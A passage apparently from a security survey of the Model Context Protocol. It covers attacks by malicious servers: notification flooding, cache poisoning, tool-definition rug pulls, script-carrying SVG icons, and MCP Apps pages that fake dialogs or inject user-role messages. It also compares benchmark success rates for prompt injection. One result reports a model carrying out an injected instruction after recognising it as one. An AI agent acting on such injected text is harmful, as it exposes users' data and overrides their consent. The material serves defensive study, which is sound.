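{ "id": 1,
  "method": "subscriptions/listen",
  "params": {
    "notifications": {
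      "toolsListChanged": true,
      "resourceSubscriptions": ["travel://baggage-rules"] } } }
```

The server first confirms which of these types it will send. It MUST NOT send the others, so this client should not be notified when prompts change. Each notification on the stream includes the id of the request that opened it, which is 1 in this example. The client can enforce the rule by discarding change notifications that have an unknown id or a type it didn't request.

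The client can choose among four types of notification: changes to the tool, prompt and resource lists, and updates to particular resources. None of them covers changes to the server's instructions, so the client learns of those only when it requests the server's description again.

Progress and log messages arrive with the reply to the call they concern, not on this stream. According to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a client that wants log messages must request them for each call by stating the lowest severity it wants. If it leaves this out, the server MUST NOT send any. Previously, a separate command set the level.

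Since logging is now deprecated, the project advises local servers to write to stderr, a program's standard error output, instead. The notification rules don't cover stderr, so a host that displays or stores this output still needs its own limits. An agent that reads the stored file faces the same injection risk as before.

The revision also added cache lifetimes, which let a client reuse an earlier result. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires them on lists of tools, prompts and resources, on resource contents, and on the server's description of itself. A lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds lets the client treat a result as fresh for five minutes. The server may change the underlying data sooner. If a relevant change notification arrives during that time, the client should treat its copy as out of date immediately.

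Caching reduces how often a client fetches new text, but it can also keep malicious text in use. The caching rules set no maximum lifetime, so an attacker who controlled a server for an hour could return a malicious tool description with a lifetime of one year. A client that trusted that lifetime could keep using the description after the operator repaired the server. A change notification would clear the cached copy only if the client had subscribed, so clients should set their own maximum lifetime.

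The server also labels each cached result "public" or "private". A gateway that serves many users may give all of them the same copy of a public result, which could spread a malicious description to more users. If an honest server wrongly labels one user's data as public, the gateway could show it to someone else. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the Python SDK cautiously gives results a lifetime of zero and the label "private" by default, and clients may ignore the hints.

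These limits don't cover connections that use an older revision. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* explains that a server built with the official PHP SDK still accepts the old command for subscribing to a resource. Over HTTP, the server delivers any waiting notifications to such a client with the reply to the client's next request.

### Flooding the client

A malicious server can send so many messages, or such large ones, that the client slows down or runs out of storage. Zhao and colleagues describe launching this attack from a server's startup code, tools and resources, using progress updates, log messages and change notifications. They didn't test flooding separately, so it isn't clear how much traffic particular hosts can handle.

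Stored logs need a limit. If a server sends 1,000 log messages per second and each is 10 kilobytes, the client receives 10 megabytes per second. Saving them all would use 36 gigabytes of storage in an hour.

The Model Context Protocol recommends limits on notifications but doesn't specify numerical values. Servers SHOULD limit the rate of log messages, and the rules for progress notifications recommend that both sides prevent flooding. The progress value MUST increase with every notification, but this doesn't limit how many a server can send, because the value can be a fraction and increase by a tiny amount each time.

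The client has to provide the real protection. Rostamzadeh and colleagues, who assign each attack to the part of the system best placed to stop it first, also put this one with the client. It can take several steps:

- It can leave out the log level when it doesn't need logs, and the progress token, a label that lets the server report on a call, when it doesn't need updates.
- It can discard progress messages for calls that have finished or that never had a token.
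- It can limit the size and number of messages it accepts, and delete old logs automatically.
- It can end a call that exceeds the limit. Under the July 2026 revision, closing the stream also loses the tool's result, and the client would have to make the call again to get it.

A change notification is small, but each one may lead the client to fetch a whole list. Under the caching rules, the client can limit this work by marking its copy as out of date and fetching a new one only when it needs the list. Even if a thousand notifications arrive between two uses, the client then fetches the list only once.

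Frequent changes to a tool list could also cost the user money, because they can cancel the discount that some model providers give for recently processed text. The Model Context Protocol changelog recommends that servers keep their tools in a consistent order, partly to preserve this discount. A malicious server could change its list repeatedly to make the user lose the discount, though the attacker would earn nothing from this.

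### Can a tool list change without notice?

Shen and colleagues state that current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Their entry describes how an attacker could exploit this but reports no test and names no clients. The claim is plausible for the clients of March 2026, but the entry doesn't show how many behaved this way.

The protocol allows a list to change without notice. The Model Context Protocol rules let a server provide cache lifetimes without offering change notifications, and the server can change its tools before a lifetime ends. A malicious server can also promise notifications and not send them. Even when a notification arrives, it goes only to the client, and the host still has to decide whether to tell the user.

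Altering a tool's definition after the user has approved it is a known attack, often called a rug pull. A client can detect it by storing the approved definitions and comparing them with every new list it fetches. This works whether or not the server sends a notification. If a definition has changed, the client can show the user the difference and ask for approval again.

The same check is less effective for prompt templates. The list contains each template's name, description and the details the user must provide, but not the finished text. A server can therefore change the text it returns when the user picks a template without changing the list. To catch such a change, the host would have to show or inspect the text at each use.

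### Events that go straight to a running agent

Some hosts go beyond the standard notifications and let outside events enter a running agent session, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does with its channels feature. If an event includes a message for the agent, the text can reach the model without the separate fetch that follows a standard change notification.

The sender's identity matters as well as the server's. Suppose an honest server forwards messages from a team's group chat to a coding agent. The user trusts the server, but anyone in the chat could write an instruction for the agent, and checking which server delivered the message wouldn't reveal who wrote it. The server or host would also need to check each sender's account against an approved list, rather than approving the whole chat room, since a room can contain strangers. Even then, an approved colleague might paste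 in an email from someone else, so the agent should still need permission before it takes a risky action.

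## What can go wrong when a client displays a server's content?

An attack through text passed to the model succeeds only if the model acts on it, but displaying a server's content can cause harm without the model's involvement. Many hosts draw their windows with a browser engine, which runs any script placed where scripts are allowed. A careless client can therefore run an attacker's code just by showing a picture or a page. Even if the client prevents this, a server that controls part of the screen can imitate the host's own interface, and the user may trust the imitation.

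### Icons that contain scripts

Since the November 2025 revision, servers can supply icons for themselves and their tools. A server can send an icon as a web address or as image data. One of the formats, SVG, describes a picture as text and can contain scripts.

Felix Billières, a security researcher who writes as Elliot Belt, examined what happens when a client handles such an icon carelessly. Belt, in *MCP SVG Icon Injection*, describes this chain:

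1. The attacker runs a server that looks like an ordinary analytics service and puts a script in its icon.
2. The user adds the server, and the client receives the icon as soon as it connects.
3. The client inserts the SVG text into its own page as markup, instead of loading it as an image.
4. The browser engine runs the script immediately. The user sees a normal icon and doesn't have to click anything.

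Belt attached the script to an animation that doesn't change the picture. Some filters remove the more obvious kinds of script from an SVG but leave animation events in place.

The damage a script can do depends on how much access the client gives its pages. Many desktop clients use Electron, a framework for building desktop programs from web pages. Its recommended settings prevent a page's scripts from accessing the operating system. If a developer turns those protections off, a script in an icon can start other programs on the user's computer.

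Belt tried the attack on three clients:

| Client | Result |
|---|---|
| A small browser client that Belt wrote | The script ran and opened a message box |
| A small Electron client that Belt wrote, with the protections off | The script ran a harmless system command and sent the output to the attacker's server, while the window looked normal |
| Cursor, a code editor | The editor connected and loaded three tools, but blocked the script |

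Cursor used a library that removes dangerous markup and a browser feature that rejects unchecked text where markup is expected. The tests demonstrate how a client could run scripts from icons, but they don't show that any released MCP client does.

Belt argues that real community tools use the same unsafe Electron settings, and cites a vulnerability in MCP Manager for Claude Desktop. But Belt's comparison table lists that flaw as command injection through a configuration, which is a different problem. Corgea's *dbgate-web* describes a closer match outside MCP. DbGate, a database tool, inserted SVG icons into its page as markup. Its desktop version ran on Electron with the protections off, so a malicious icon could lead to code running on the user's computer.

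### What the rules require for icons

Belt reported the problem to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative", as it did with the phantom task attack. Anthropic said the specification deliberately makes sanitising icons optional because some clients run in trusted environments. It said each client's developers should decide how much sanitising it needs, and pointed to Cursor as a client that already handled icons correctly.

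A client that inserts an SVG without sanitising it probably does not comply fully with the specification, although Belt says it does. The November 2025 rules recommend SVG support and permit sanitising without requiring it, but the Model Context Protocol also requires clients to treat icons as untrusted and take "appropriate security precautions". A client that lets an icon run code does not seem to have met that requirement.

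Belt's argument that the rules are vague is stronger. The rules don't specify a sufficient precaution, and their wording varies between documents. SEP-973, the proposal that introduced icons to the Model Context Protocol, uses MUST for precautions with SVGs, while the protocol's C# SDK documentation uses SHOULD.

Both documents also tell clients to check that an icon's address is on the client's or server's own domain, or on a trusted one. This doesn't stop a malicious server, which can host the icon on its own domain.

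The simplest fix is to load the icon as an ordinary image, because browsers don't run scripts in SVGs loaded that way. Clients need this fix under the July 2026 revision too. That revision removed the handshake that delivered one of Belt's malicious icons, but the others arrived with the tool list, which clients still fetch.

### Flaws in released clients

Developers have fixed similar flaws in other parts of real clients:

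- **MCP Inspector**, a tool for testing servers, mishandled a redirect address that it received from a remote server and displayed. According to OSV's *GHSA-g9hg-qhmf-q45m* (2025), connecting to an untrusted server could lead to commands running on the developer's computer. OSV lists the severity as 8.6 out of 10.
- **5ire**, a desktop MCP client, displayed HTML without removing scripts. PointGuard AI reports that a script could then use functions the client made available to its pages, including one that added new MCP servers, which could let an attacker run commands. Version 0.15.3 fixed the flaw.
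- **DeepChat**, another desktop client, let content in a chat reach the function that opens links outside the program. SecureLayer7 describes a patch that allows only five types of address and so prevents a link from launching a local file. In its view, the patch limits the attack but doesn't fully stop it.

Only the Inspector advisory identifies a malicious server as the source of the script. In 5ire and DeepChat, the danger came from displayed content in general, which could include text from a server.

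### How MCP Apps isolates a page

The purpose of MCP Apps is to run a server's code. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) proposed the extension. According to modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Apps in Practice*, it works with core revisions from before and after July 2026.

The page is a resource whose address, given in the tool's description, begins with ui://. For a seat map, the travel server could return the following:

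```json
{ "uri": "ui://travel/seat-map",
  "mimeType": "text/html;profile=mcp-app",
  "text": "(the HTML page)",
  "_meta": {
    "ui": {
      "csp": { "connectDomains": ["https://api.travel.example"] },
      "permissions": { "geolocation": {} },
      "prefersBorder": false } } }
```

Salomon and colleagues required servers to declare pages in advance so that hosts could load and inspect them before the tool runs. They postponed two alternatives, pages embedded in tool results and pages on outside websites, partly because hosts would find them harder to review.

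If the host is itself a website, it must put the sandboxed frame containing the server's page inside a second sandboxed frame, which relays messages between that page and the host. The outer frame must have a different origin from the host, so the browser treats it as a separate website. This prevents the server's page from reading or changing the host's page, or reading the host's cookies and stored data.

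The csp field sets a content security policy, a list of domains that the page may contact or load files from. If the server leaves it out, the page can't connect to any outside domain. The host may shorten the list but MUST NOT add to it. The page can also request access to the camera, microphone, location or clipboard, and the host may deny it.

Since the server's author writes the list of domains, a malicious server can include its own. It may not need to, because the page can send data to the server by calling one of its tools. The policy is more useful when the server is honest but someone else's script gets into the page, since that script can't send data directly to an undeclared website. Server authors can weaken this protection by declaring a domain where anyone can publish. An example in SEP-1865 allows files from jsDelivr, a service that distributes public code packages from many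 authors.

### What an app can ask the host to do

An app can affect things outside its frame only by sending messages to the host:

| Message | Effect | User approval under SEP-1865 |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | The host passes the call to the app's server | Optional |
| Send a chat message | Text enters the conversation in the "user" role, and the model may respond | Optional |
| Update the model's context | The model receives the text in later turns | Not mentioned, though the host may refuse or display the update |
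| Open a link | The host opens the address in the user's browser | Not required, though the host may refuse |
| Change the display | The app fills the window or floats above the conversation | Not mentioned, though the host may refuse |

**Tool calls.** A server can reserve a tool for its app, for example to refresh a list of seats. The host must hide that tool from the model. It must also reject an app's call to any tool that the server hasn't made available to apps. The MCP Apps announcement says hosts "can require explicit approval" for an app's calls, which leaves the decision to the host. A malicious server gains little when its app calls the server's tools, because the server already controls what they do. Approval is more useful when an honest server has a powerful tool, such as one that makes payments, and an attacker has tampered with the app's page.

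An app can also send chat messages asking the host to use the user's other tools. In the Model Context Protocol overview's example, an app asks the host to "schedule this meeting", and the host does so through a connected service if the user consents. A malicious seat map could ask for the user's recent emails in the same way. The message would arrive in the "user" role, even though the user might never have typed or seen it. A user has to pick a prompt template before it is used, but an app can send such a message at any time while its page is open.

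**Context updates** let an app give the model information without prompting it to respond. For example, a seat map can report that the user picked seat 14A, but a malicious app could falsely report that the user had agreed to a more expensive fare. The host may hold the update until the user's next message, so the model could receive the false statement alongside a genuine request. If the app sends another update before then, the host should deliver only the latest one.

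Snyk's *mcp-apps* (2026), an automated audit of a package of instructions for building apps, flagged context updates and tool calls as a path for prompt injection. This finding is based on what the functions allow, and the audit doesn't report a successful attack.

Elicitation's URL mode requires the client to show the full address and get the user's consent. SEP-1865 doesn't require this for links that an app opens, so a malicious server could use an app to avoid those checks. A host can prevent this by showing the same consent dialog in both cases.

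### A stranger's script in an honest server's page

MCP Appium is a server that helps AI assistants test mobile apps. One of its tools produced a page listing the buttons and text fields it found in the app under test. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-58500 Detail* (2026), versions before 1.85.10 copied their labels into the page without making sure the browser would treat them as plain text.

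Anyone who controlled the tested app could hide a script in a label. When the tester's client displayed the page, the script ran and could call MCP tools, for example to take screenshots. The developers confirmed and fixed this flaw, and the NVD entry doesn't mention any attacks on users.

A sandbox would not have prevented the attack, because the script ran inside the page and used the same messages as the page's own code. SEP-1865's default content policy would not have helped either, because it allows scripts written directly in the page, and the browser can't distinguish the author's scripts from any others. Asking the user to approve each tool call from the page could have stopped the attack, if the user had recognised the call as suspicious.

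The Appium tool seems to have followed an older pattern, in which the server put the data into the page before sending it. MCP Apps delivers the page and the tool's data separately, so a host can check a fixed page in advance. But if the page's code inserts the data as markup, the page has the same flaw.

### What the protections cover

Each protection in SEP-1865 has gaps, some of which the others can partly fill:

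| Protection | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed frame | Access to the host's page, cookies and stored data | Misleading content inside the frame, or heavy use of the processor and memory |
| Content security policy | Connections to undeclared domains | Connections to declared domains, or data sent through tool calls |
| Review of the page in advance | Known malicious pages and obvious malicious code | Misleading text that arrives later as data, or scripts that change on a declared domain |
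| Approval of tool calls | Calls that the user recognises as wrong and refuses | False text sent to the model through context updates |
| Log of the app's messages | Nothing at the time, but it helps an investigation later | Deception on the screen, which the log doesn't record |

SEP-1865 suggests that hosts fingerprint each page to detect whether the server has changed it since the review. A server may leave its app pages out of its resource list and its change notifications, so the host can't rely on either to learn of a new version.

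These protections work only if hosts implement them correctly. The MCP Apps working group aims to verify hosts' sandboxing, permissions and content policies with a shared set of tests.

### Imitation dialogs

Salomon and colleagues include phishing in their threat model and acknowledge that an app can display misleading content despite the sandbox. They don't report testing this on users, so the attacks below are possibilities that follow from the design.

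The simplest attack is a fake sign-in box. A malicious seat map could show a message that the user's session has expired, followed by a password field. The server supplies everything inside the frame, whereas the client draws an elicitation form itself. The page can send the password back to the server through a tool call.

The host may make the imitation more convincing. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, hosts can provide their colours, fonts and border styles so that apps match the rest of the interface. An app can also request to have no visible border, as the seat map does in the example above, or to fill the window. These options have legitimate uses, but they make it harder for users to see where the host's interface ends.

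An imitation approval dialog doesn't grant any permission in the host. If the seat map draws a box with the question "Allow access to your email?", clicking "Allow" only sends the click to the app. The app could then send a chat message in the user's role stating that the user has agreed. A host that requires approval in its own dialog would still stop the action, but one that lets the model judge consent from the conversation might not. The app could also tell the user to click "Allow" in the next dialog to keep their seat, and that dialog could be the host's real one.

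SEP-1865 recommends that hosts clearly mark the boundary of an app's frame. A host can do this by always drawing a border around the app and showing the server's name on it, even if the app asks for no border. It can also show its own approval dialogs in a part of the window that apps cannot cover, even in full-screen mode.

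## How often do these attacks succeed in tests?

Published success rates for attacks through MCP servers range from under 1% to 100%, but very few of them concern server-initiated features. One study gives a rate for sampling, and none appears to give one for elicitation. Most of the other rates are for poisoned tool descriptions. They measure how readily a model follows untrusted text, but not what happens when a server sends the client a request.

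### A 67% success rate for sampling

Maloyan and Namiot tested whether MCP itself makes prompt injection easier. They worked from the first revision of the protocol and assembled 847 attack scenarios, adapting 710 from two existing benchmarks for AI agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and writing 137 new ones about sampling and attacks that spread between servers. They ran the scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Four ordinary servers gave the models access to files, code repositories, databases and Slack, and a fifth server was hostile. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models the same tools as direct function calls, without MCP, and used the same attack texts.

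| Where the attack enters | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 points |
| Tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 points |
| Another server | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 points |
| Sampling request | No equivalent | 67.2% | None |

Sampling attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on Claude, 71.4% on GPT-4o and 72.1% on Llama. The server obtained sensitive context in 42.1% to 61.2% of cases, depending on the model. With one compromised server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server connected and 78.3% of the time when five were connected.

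The sampling figure has no baseline because a tool can't request a completion through direct function calls. The figure doesn't show how much risk sampling adds. The nearest comparison is the 52.1% for tool responses, since a malicious server could put its instructions there instead. But the paper doesn't report whether the two attacks used the same text, so the 15-point gap could come from differences in wording.

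Another reason not to rely on the 67.2% is that the paper lists the attacker's goals but doesn't define what counted as success. The rate also rests on fewer than 137 scenarios, because the 137 include the attacks between servers. The paper reports that 31.7% to 44.6% of sampling attacks persisted into later sessions, but doesn't explain how that could happen when completions go back to the server and not into the chat.

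The paper also doesn't name the client that ran the sampling requests, and its mistake about which side declares sampling makes it harder to assume that the test client behaved like a real host. It doesn't report whether Claude Desktop, Cursor or Continue, the three products whose screens the researchers inspected, accepted sampling requests, so the rate may describe only software built for the experiment.

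The paper's headline claim that MCP raises attack success by 23–41% doesn't match its own table, where the smallest difference is 16.6 percentage points. It doesn't match the relative increases either, which range from 53% for resources to 211% for attacks between servers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a PhD thesis, gives the range as 16.6 to 41.6 points. It also changes the average success rate with MCP from 52.8% to 53.7%, which is the unweighted average of the three attacks that have a baseline and excludes sampling.

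The study is reasonable evidence that models from 2024 often followed instructions in sampling prompts, but weak evidence of how often such an attack would work in a product people use. Unit 42 attacked a real product, a coding copilot, but did not report success rates.

### Twelve malicious servers

Zhao and colleagues classified attacks by the part of the server that carries them. Three of their twelve categories cover the server's description, its launch settings and its startup code. In the other nine, an attacker tampers with the description, the code or the returned text of a tool, resource or prompt template.

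In this scheme, sampling abuse is one variant of an attack in a tool's or resource's code. In one example, a tool presented as a poem writer has the user's model draft advertisements for the attacker's product.

The researchers built one malicious server per category and tested them in Claude Desktop, Cursor and fast-agent, with five models from 2024 and 2025. They ran each attack 15 times for each pairing of host and model, starting a new conversation each time. They counted an attempt as successful if the server achieved its aim without the host or model stopping it.

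Six servers succeeded in every attempt, including the three with malicious code in a tool, a resource or a prompt template. The tool attack used hidden code, which doesn't need to persuade a model or get a user to fill in a form. Its 100% success rate therefore doesn't apply to sampling or elicitation, although they belong to the same category.

The results varied much more when the attack depended on the model's reaction to text:

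| Model and host | Altered resource text | Altered prompt template |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop | 100% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 in Claude Desktop | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in fast-agent | 13.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o in fast-agent | 100% | 100% |
| o3 in fast-agent | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in fast-agent | 93.3% | 0% |
| Average | 67.8% | 61.1% |

The paper reports an average of 46.7% for prompt templates, but its six results for them average 61.1%. It has no results for either attack in Cursor.

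OpenAI's o3 ignored the malicious resource every time and followed the malicious template every time, while Gemini did nearly the reverse. A model's resistance to attacks through one feature therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to attacks through another. However, each category had only one test server, so the difference could also come from the wording of those two attacks.

A host's system prompt can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. GPT-4o followed a poisoned tool description in every attempt in fast-agent but never in Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent a copy of Cursor's system prompt, the success rate there fell to 6.7%, or one attempt in 15.

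A separate test measured how often a misleading description got a model to choose a malicious resource. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it every time, Claude Sonnet 4 in 66.7% of attempts, Claude Opus 4 in 53.3% and o3 in 13.3%. At the time, none of the three hosts let the model choose resources, so these results apply only to hosts that do.

### What scanners found

The same researchers wrote a program that assembles malicious servers from ready-made parts and used it to produce 120, ten per category. They then ran two popular open-source scanners on these servers.

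The first, mcp-scan, focuses on tool descriptions and the flow of data between tools. It detected four of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It also has to start a server to scan it, so malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes.

The second, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, has a language model read the server's code and configuration. It did much better on code than on misleading text:

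| Where the malicious part was | Servers detected by AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|
| Resource code | 10 of 10 |
| Prompt template code | 10 of 10 |
| Tool code | 7 of 10 |
| Resource text | 7 of 10 |
| Prompt template description | 5 of 10 |
| Resource description | 0 of 10 |

Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. A company reviewing a few servers can afford that, but the cost adds up for a public directory checking thousands of servers after every update. The researchers also found the results unstable, because the scanner depends on a language model's judgement. They didn't report separately how well either scanner detects abusive sampling requests or deceptive forms.

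### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks published since then cover more attacks, but they mostly leave out server-initiated features. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling, elicitation and roots in its introduction to MCP, but none of its 17 attacks tests them. Its malicious servers include instructions in resources and prompt templates, but it doesn't report separate results for either. Its closest test to a prompt template uses a slash command in Cursor that overlaps with a built-in one and adds an instruction to reveal credentials. This attack worked in all 15 attempts.

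Two benchmarks focus on tools. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests attacks made through a tool's name, description, parameters and responses. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) also includes attacks on the host, such as replaying old messages, but the server-side attacks it presents as representative concern tools.

Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) is a much larger study, with 45 attack scenarios, 18 models and 12 agent frameworks. Its list of 25 attack types includes prompt templates but not sampling or elicitation. Shaikh and Montaruli couldn't test prompt templates because the frameworks provided no way to use them.

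Their results also show a 10.0% success rate for "notification injection", which could be misleading out of context. The test server offered a tool whose description referred to the notification channel, but it never sent a notification, so the rate measures how often that description deceived the models.

| Study | Sampling | Elicitation | Resources | Prompt templates | Notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
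| Maloyan and Namiot | 67.2% | No test | 47.8% | No test | No test |
| Zhao and colleagues | No separate rate | No separate rate | 67.8% for altered text | 61.1% for altered text | No separate rate |
| Yang and colleagues | No test | No test | No separate rate | No separate rate | No test |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | No test | No test | No separate rate in the main results | No test | 10.0%, without a real notification |

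Elicitation is harder to test automatically than tool poisoning, because a test of a deceptive form needs people to answer it.

### Results for 2026 models

Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests on 22–24 July 2026, a few days before the new MCP revision. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models: 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 (two of 465 cases), 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

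Newer models weren't always safer. Anthropic's models improved from one generation to the next, but 43.7% of attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3, about twice the 21.6% for Mistral Large 2. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the instruction even after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

The lowest success rates may understate how often a real attacker who adapts would succeed. The scenarios used published techniques, and the researchers acknowledge that some models may have seen similar attacks in training. A real attacker could keep changing the wording until an attack worked.

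Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) measured much higher rates in *COPEX*. They tested nine models on 25 types of attack, running each model in the same agent software. The attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 44.3% against Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% against Grok 4.3. Some of these attacks happen where the model can't detect them. One redirects the client's network connection and succeeded against every model, so a better model would not have helped.

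WebMCP, a related protocol through which web pages offer tools to agents, allows a more direct comparison across model generations. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested the same attacks on older and newer models. Three of the attacks relied on the wording of a tool's description, with mixed results. In one, Claude's failure rate fell from 75% for 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Opus 4.6, while OpenAI's rose slightly, from 72% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-5.4. In another, OpenAI's rate fell from 72% to 35%, and neither Claude model ever failed. The third didn't work on any model. Attacks that exploited the way pages register tools still worked almost every time.

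Better resistance to prompt injection would probably help against some sampling attacks, such as a request to reveal data from the model's context. It would do little against the poem tool that requests advertisements, because writing an advertisement is an ordinary task that the model has no reason to refuse.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

GPT-5.5 appears in both of the large 2026 studies, with a failure rate of 12.4% in Shaikh and Montaruli and 67.5% in COPEX. Shaikh and Montaruli mainly tested whether an attacker could get a secret file out, while COPEX also counts outcomes such as accepting manipulated content. The network attacks in COPEX don't explain the gap, because the failure rate is still 61.8% for attacks that enter through servers and tools.

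*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four tool poisoning attacks on seven clients, six of them running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rate ranged from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor. But Zhao and colleagues had recorded a 100% success rate for a poisoned tool description in Claude Desktop with the older Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model may explain the difference, but the attacks also differed, so neither figure is a reliable rating of Claude Desktop.

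Many of these tests have no real user who might refuse permission. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the test software handles the host's permission dialogs. Huang and colleagues assume that people tend to approve calls without reading them closely. They point out that Claude Desktop and Cline make users scroll sideways to see long values, so a stolen password could sit outside the visible part of the dialog. The assumption that users approve calls without close reading matters even more for sampling and elicitation, where the user's approval is the main protection.

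**Definitions of success.** Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as successful if the agent sent a call aimed at the attacker's address, even if no data arrived. Their published counts make it possible to apply stricter definitions to the same 9,215 results:

| What counts as success | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the study's signs of success | 2,113 | 22.9% |
| The attacker's address received a request | 742 | 8.1% |
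| The attacker's address received the secret | 255 | 2.8% |

The strictest figure may understate how often these attacks succeed. In 1,067 cases, the agent called a tool that would have sent the secret in a real attack, but the test used a fake version that recorded the call without contacting the network, so the secret could not arrive.

*MCPShield* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of malicious servers that can cause harm, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. If ten servers each succeed once in ten attempts, the rate is 100% because every server succeeded at least once, although only 10% of attempts did.

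Failed runs cause a similar problem. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) calculates its rate only from runs that its checking software completed. Yang and colleagues divide by all attempts, including those that fail for technical reasons. In their test of instructions hidden in a file, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 never refused to carry out the hidden command, but the attack's success rate was 0% because an error in a file path made every attempt fail.

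With only 15 attempts per attack, a 0% result doesn't prove that the attack never works. An attack with a one-in-six chance of succeeding on each attempt would still fail all 15 times about 6% of the time.

Additional test runs add evidence only if they differ from earlier ones. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited the 10,200 recorded runs of their earlier experiment on poisoned tool descriptions. The runs contained only 180 distinct requests, built from 15 tasks. The models' settings left no room for random variation, so identical requests produced identical answers.

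They also found that their scoring program wrongly took into account whether a run used a poisoned description, so it could label the same behaviour harmless in a clean run and an attack in a poisoned one. When they scored behaviour alone, 58 supposed attacks or attempted attacks turned out to be normal completions of the user's task. Three confirmed leaks of protected data remained, along with one case in which the model forwarded something without permission.

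## How widely are the features supported, and are the rules followed?

A malicious server can use sampling, elicitation or roots only against a client that supports the feature, and most clients support none of the three. Users of the other clients depend on the host and its SDK to follow rules that the specification often leaves optional.

### Client support in 2026

The MCP project's list of applications that work with the protocol, *Example Clients*, had 113 entries in late May 2026. The counts below include two clients with partial support for sampling and one with partial support for resources.

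| Feature | Clients | Share | Large hosts listed with it | Large hosts listed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 17 | 15% | VS Code, goose | Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, ChatGPT |
| Elicitation | 16 | 14% | VS Code, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex | Claude Desktop, Gemini CLI, ChatGPT |
| Roots | 9 | 8% | VS Code, Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor | Codex, Gemini CLI, ChatGPT |
| Prompt templates | 43 | 38% | VS Code, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Codex, ChatGPT |
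| Resources | 47 | 42% | VS Code, Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Codex | Cursor, Gemini CLI, ChatGPT |
| Change notifications | 24 | 21% | VS Code, Claude Code, Windsurf | Claude Desktop, Cursor, ChatGPT |
| Server instructions | 11 | 10% | VS Code, Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Claude Desktop, Cursor, ChatGPT |

Ninety of the 113 clients (80%) list no support for sampling, elicitation or roots. But this share is a poor measure of how many people are exposed, because VS Code and a one-person hobby project each count once. VS Code and goose, an open-source agent, both support every feature in the table.

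ChatGPT supports none of the features in the table, but it can display MCP Apps, which are interactive pages. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* listed 11 clients that could display them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor, VS Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot. MCP Apps therefore reached most of the large hosts within about six months of release. Eighteen months after sampling became available, the project's list showed it mostly in developer tools and smaller chat programs.

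The official list depends on community contributions and has gaps. *MCP Clients*, a page on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, compared five vendors' documentation in October 2026. According to that documentation, Cursor and Gemini CLI both support resources, which the official list doesn't show. The list also omits GitHub's command-line Copilot, which gained sampling in March 2026. The true counts are probably somewhat higher, but the pattern for sampling looks right, since only Microsoft, of the five vendors, mentioned it, for VS Code.

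The same site connected Claude Code 2.1.292 to a server that recorded each request. Claude Code declared support for roots and both modes of elicitation but not sampling, which matches Anthropic's documentation. When the test server refused the opening request of the July 2026 revision, Claude Code fell back to the November 2025 handshake, so a malicious server could still get it to use the older rules.

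Many connections will use those rules anyway for a while. On the day of the July 2026 release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out across the company's products. In August, a compatibility table from Zuplo, an API gateway company, showed Claude's hosted connectors still using the older handshake.

### Checking ten SDKs against 275 rules

A client can support a feature without following all of its rules. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, checked whether the ten official SDKs implement the rules of the June 2025 revision. They counted 275 rules in the specification:

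- 59 (21.5%) use MUST and apply in every case.
- 78 (28.4%) use MUST but apply only under some condition, such as the use of HTTP.
- 138 (50.2%) use SHOULD, MAY or similar words.

The researchers get their figure of 78.5% by counting everything outside the first group as optional. This is misleading for conditional rules, because a developer can avoid a rule for HTTP servers by not building an HTTP server, but anyone who builds one has to follow the rule.

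Checking 275 rules in ten programming languages by hand would take very long, so the researchers automated the work in three steps:

1. A program turns each SDK's source code into a list of functions, the places that call them and the conditions for each call.
2. For each rule, a language model searches this list, reads the matching code and judges whether the SDK implements the rule. If the model isn't confident, it searches again with new keywords, and as a last resort it reads the whole source.
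3. For each missing rule, a model judges whether the omission would let an attacker control what a message contains or when it is sent. If so, the omission counts as a potential risk.

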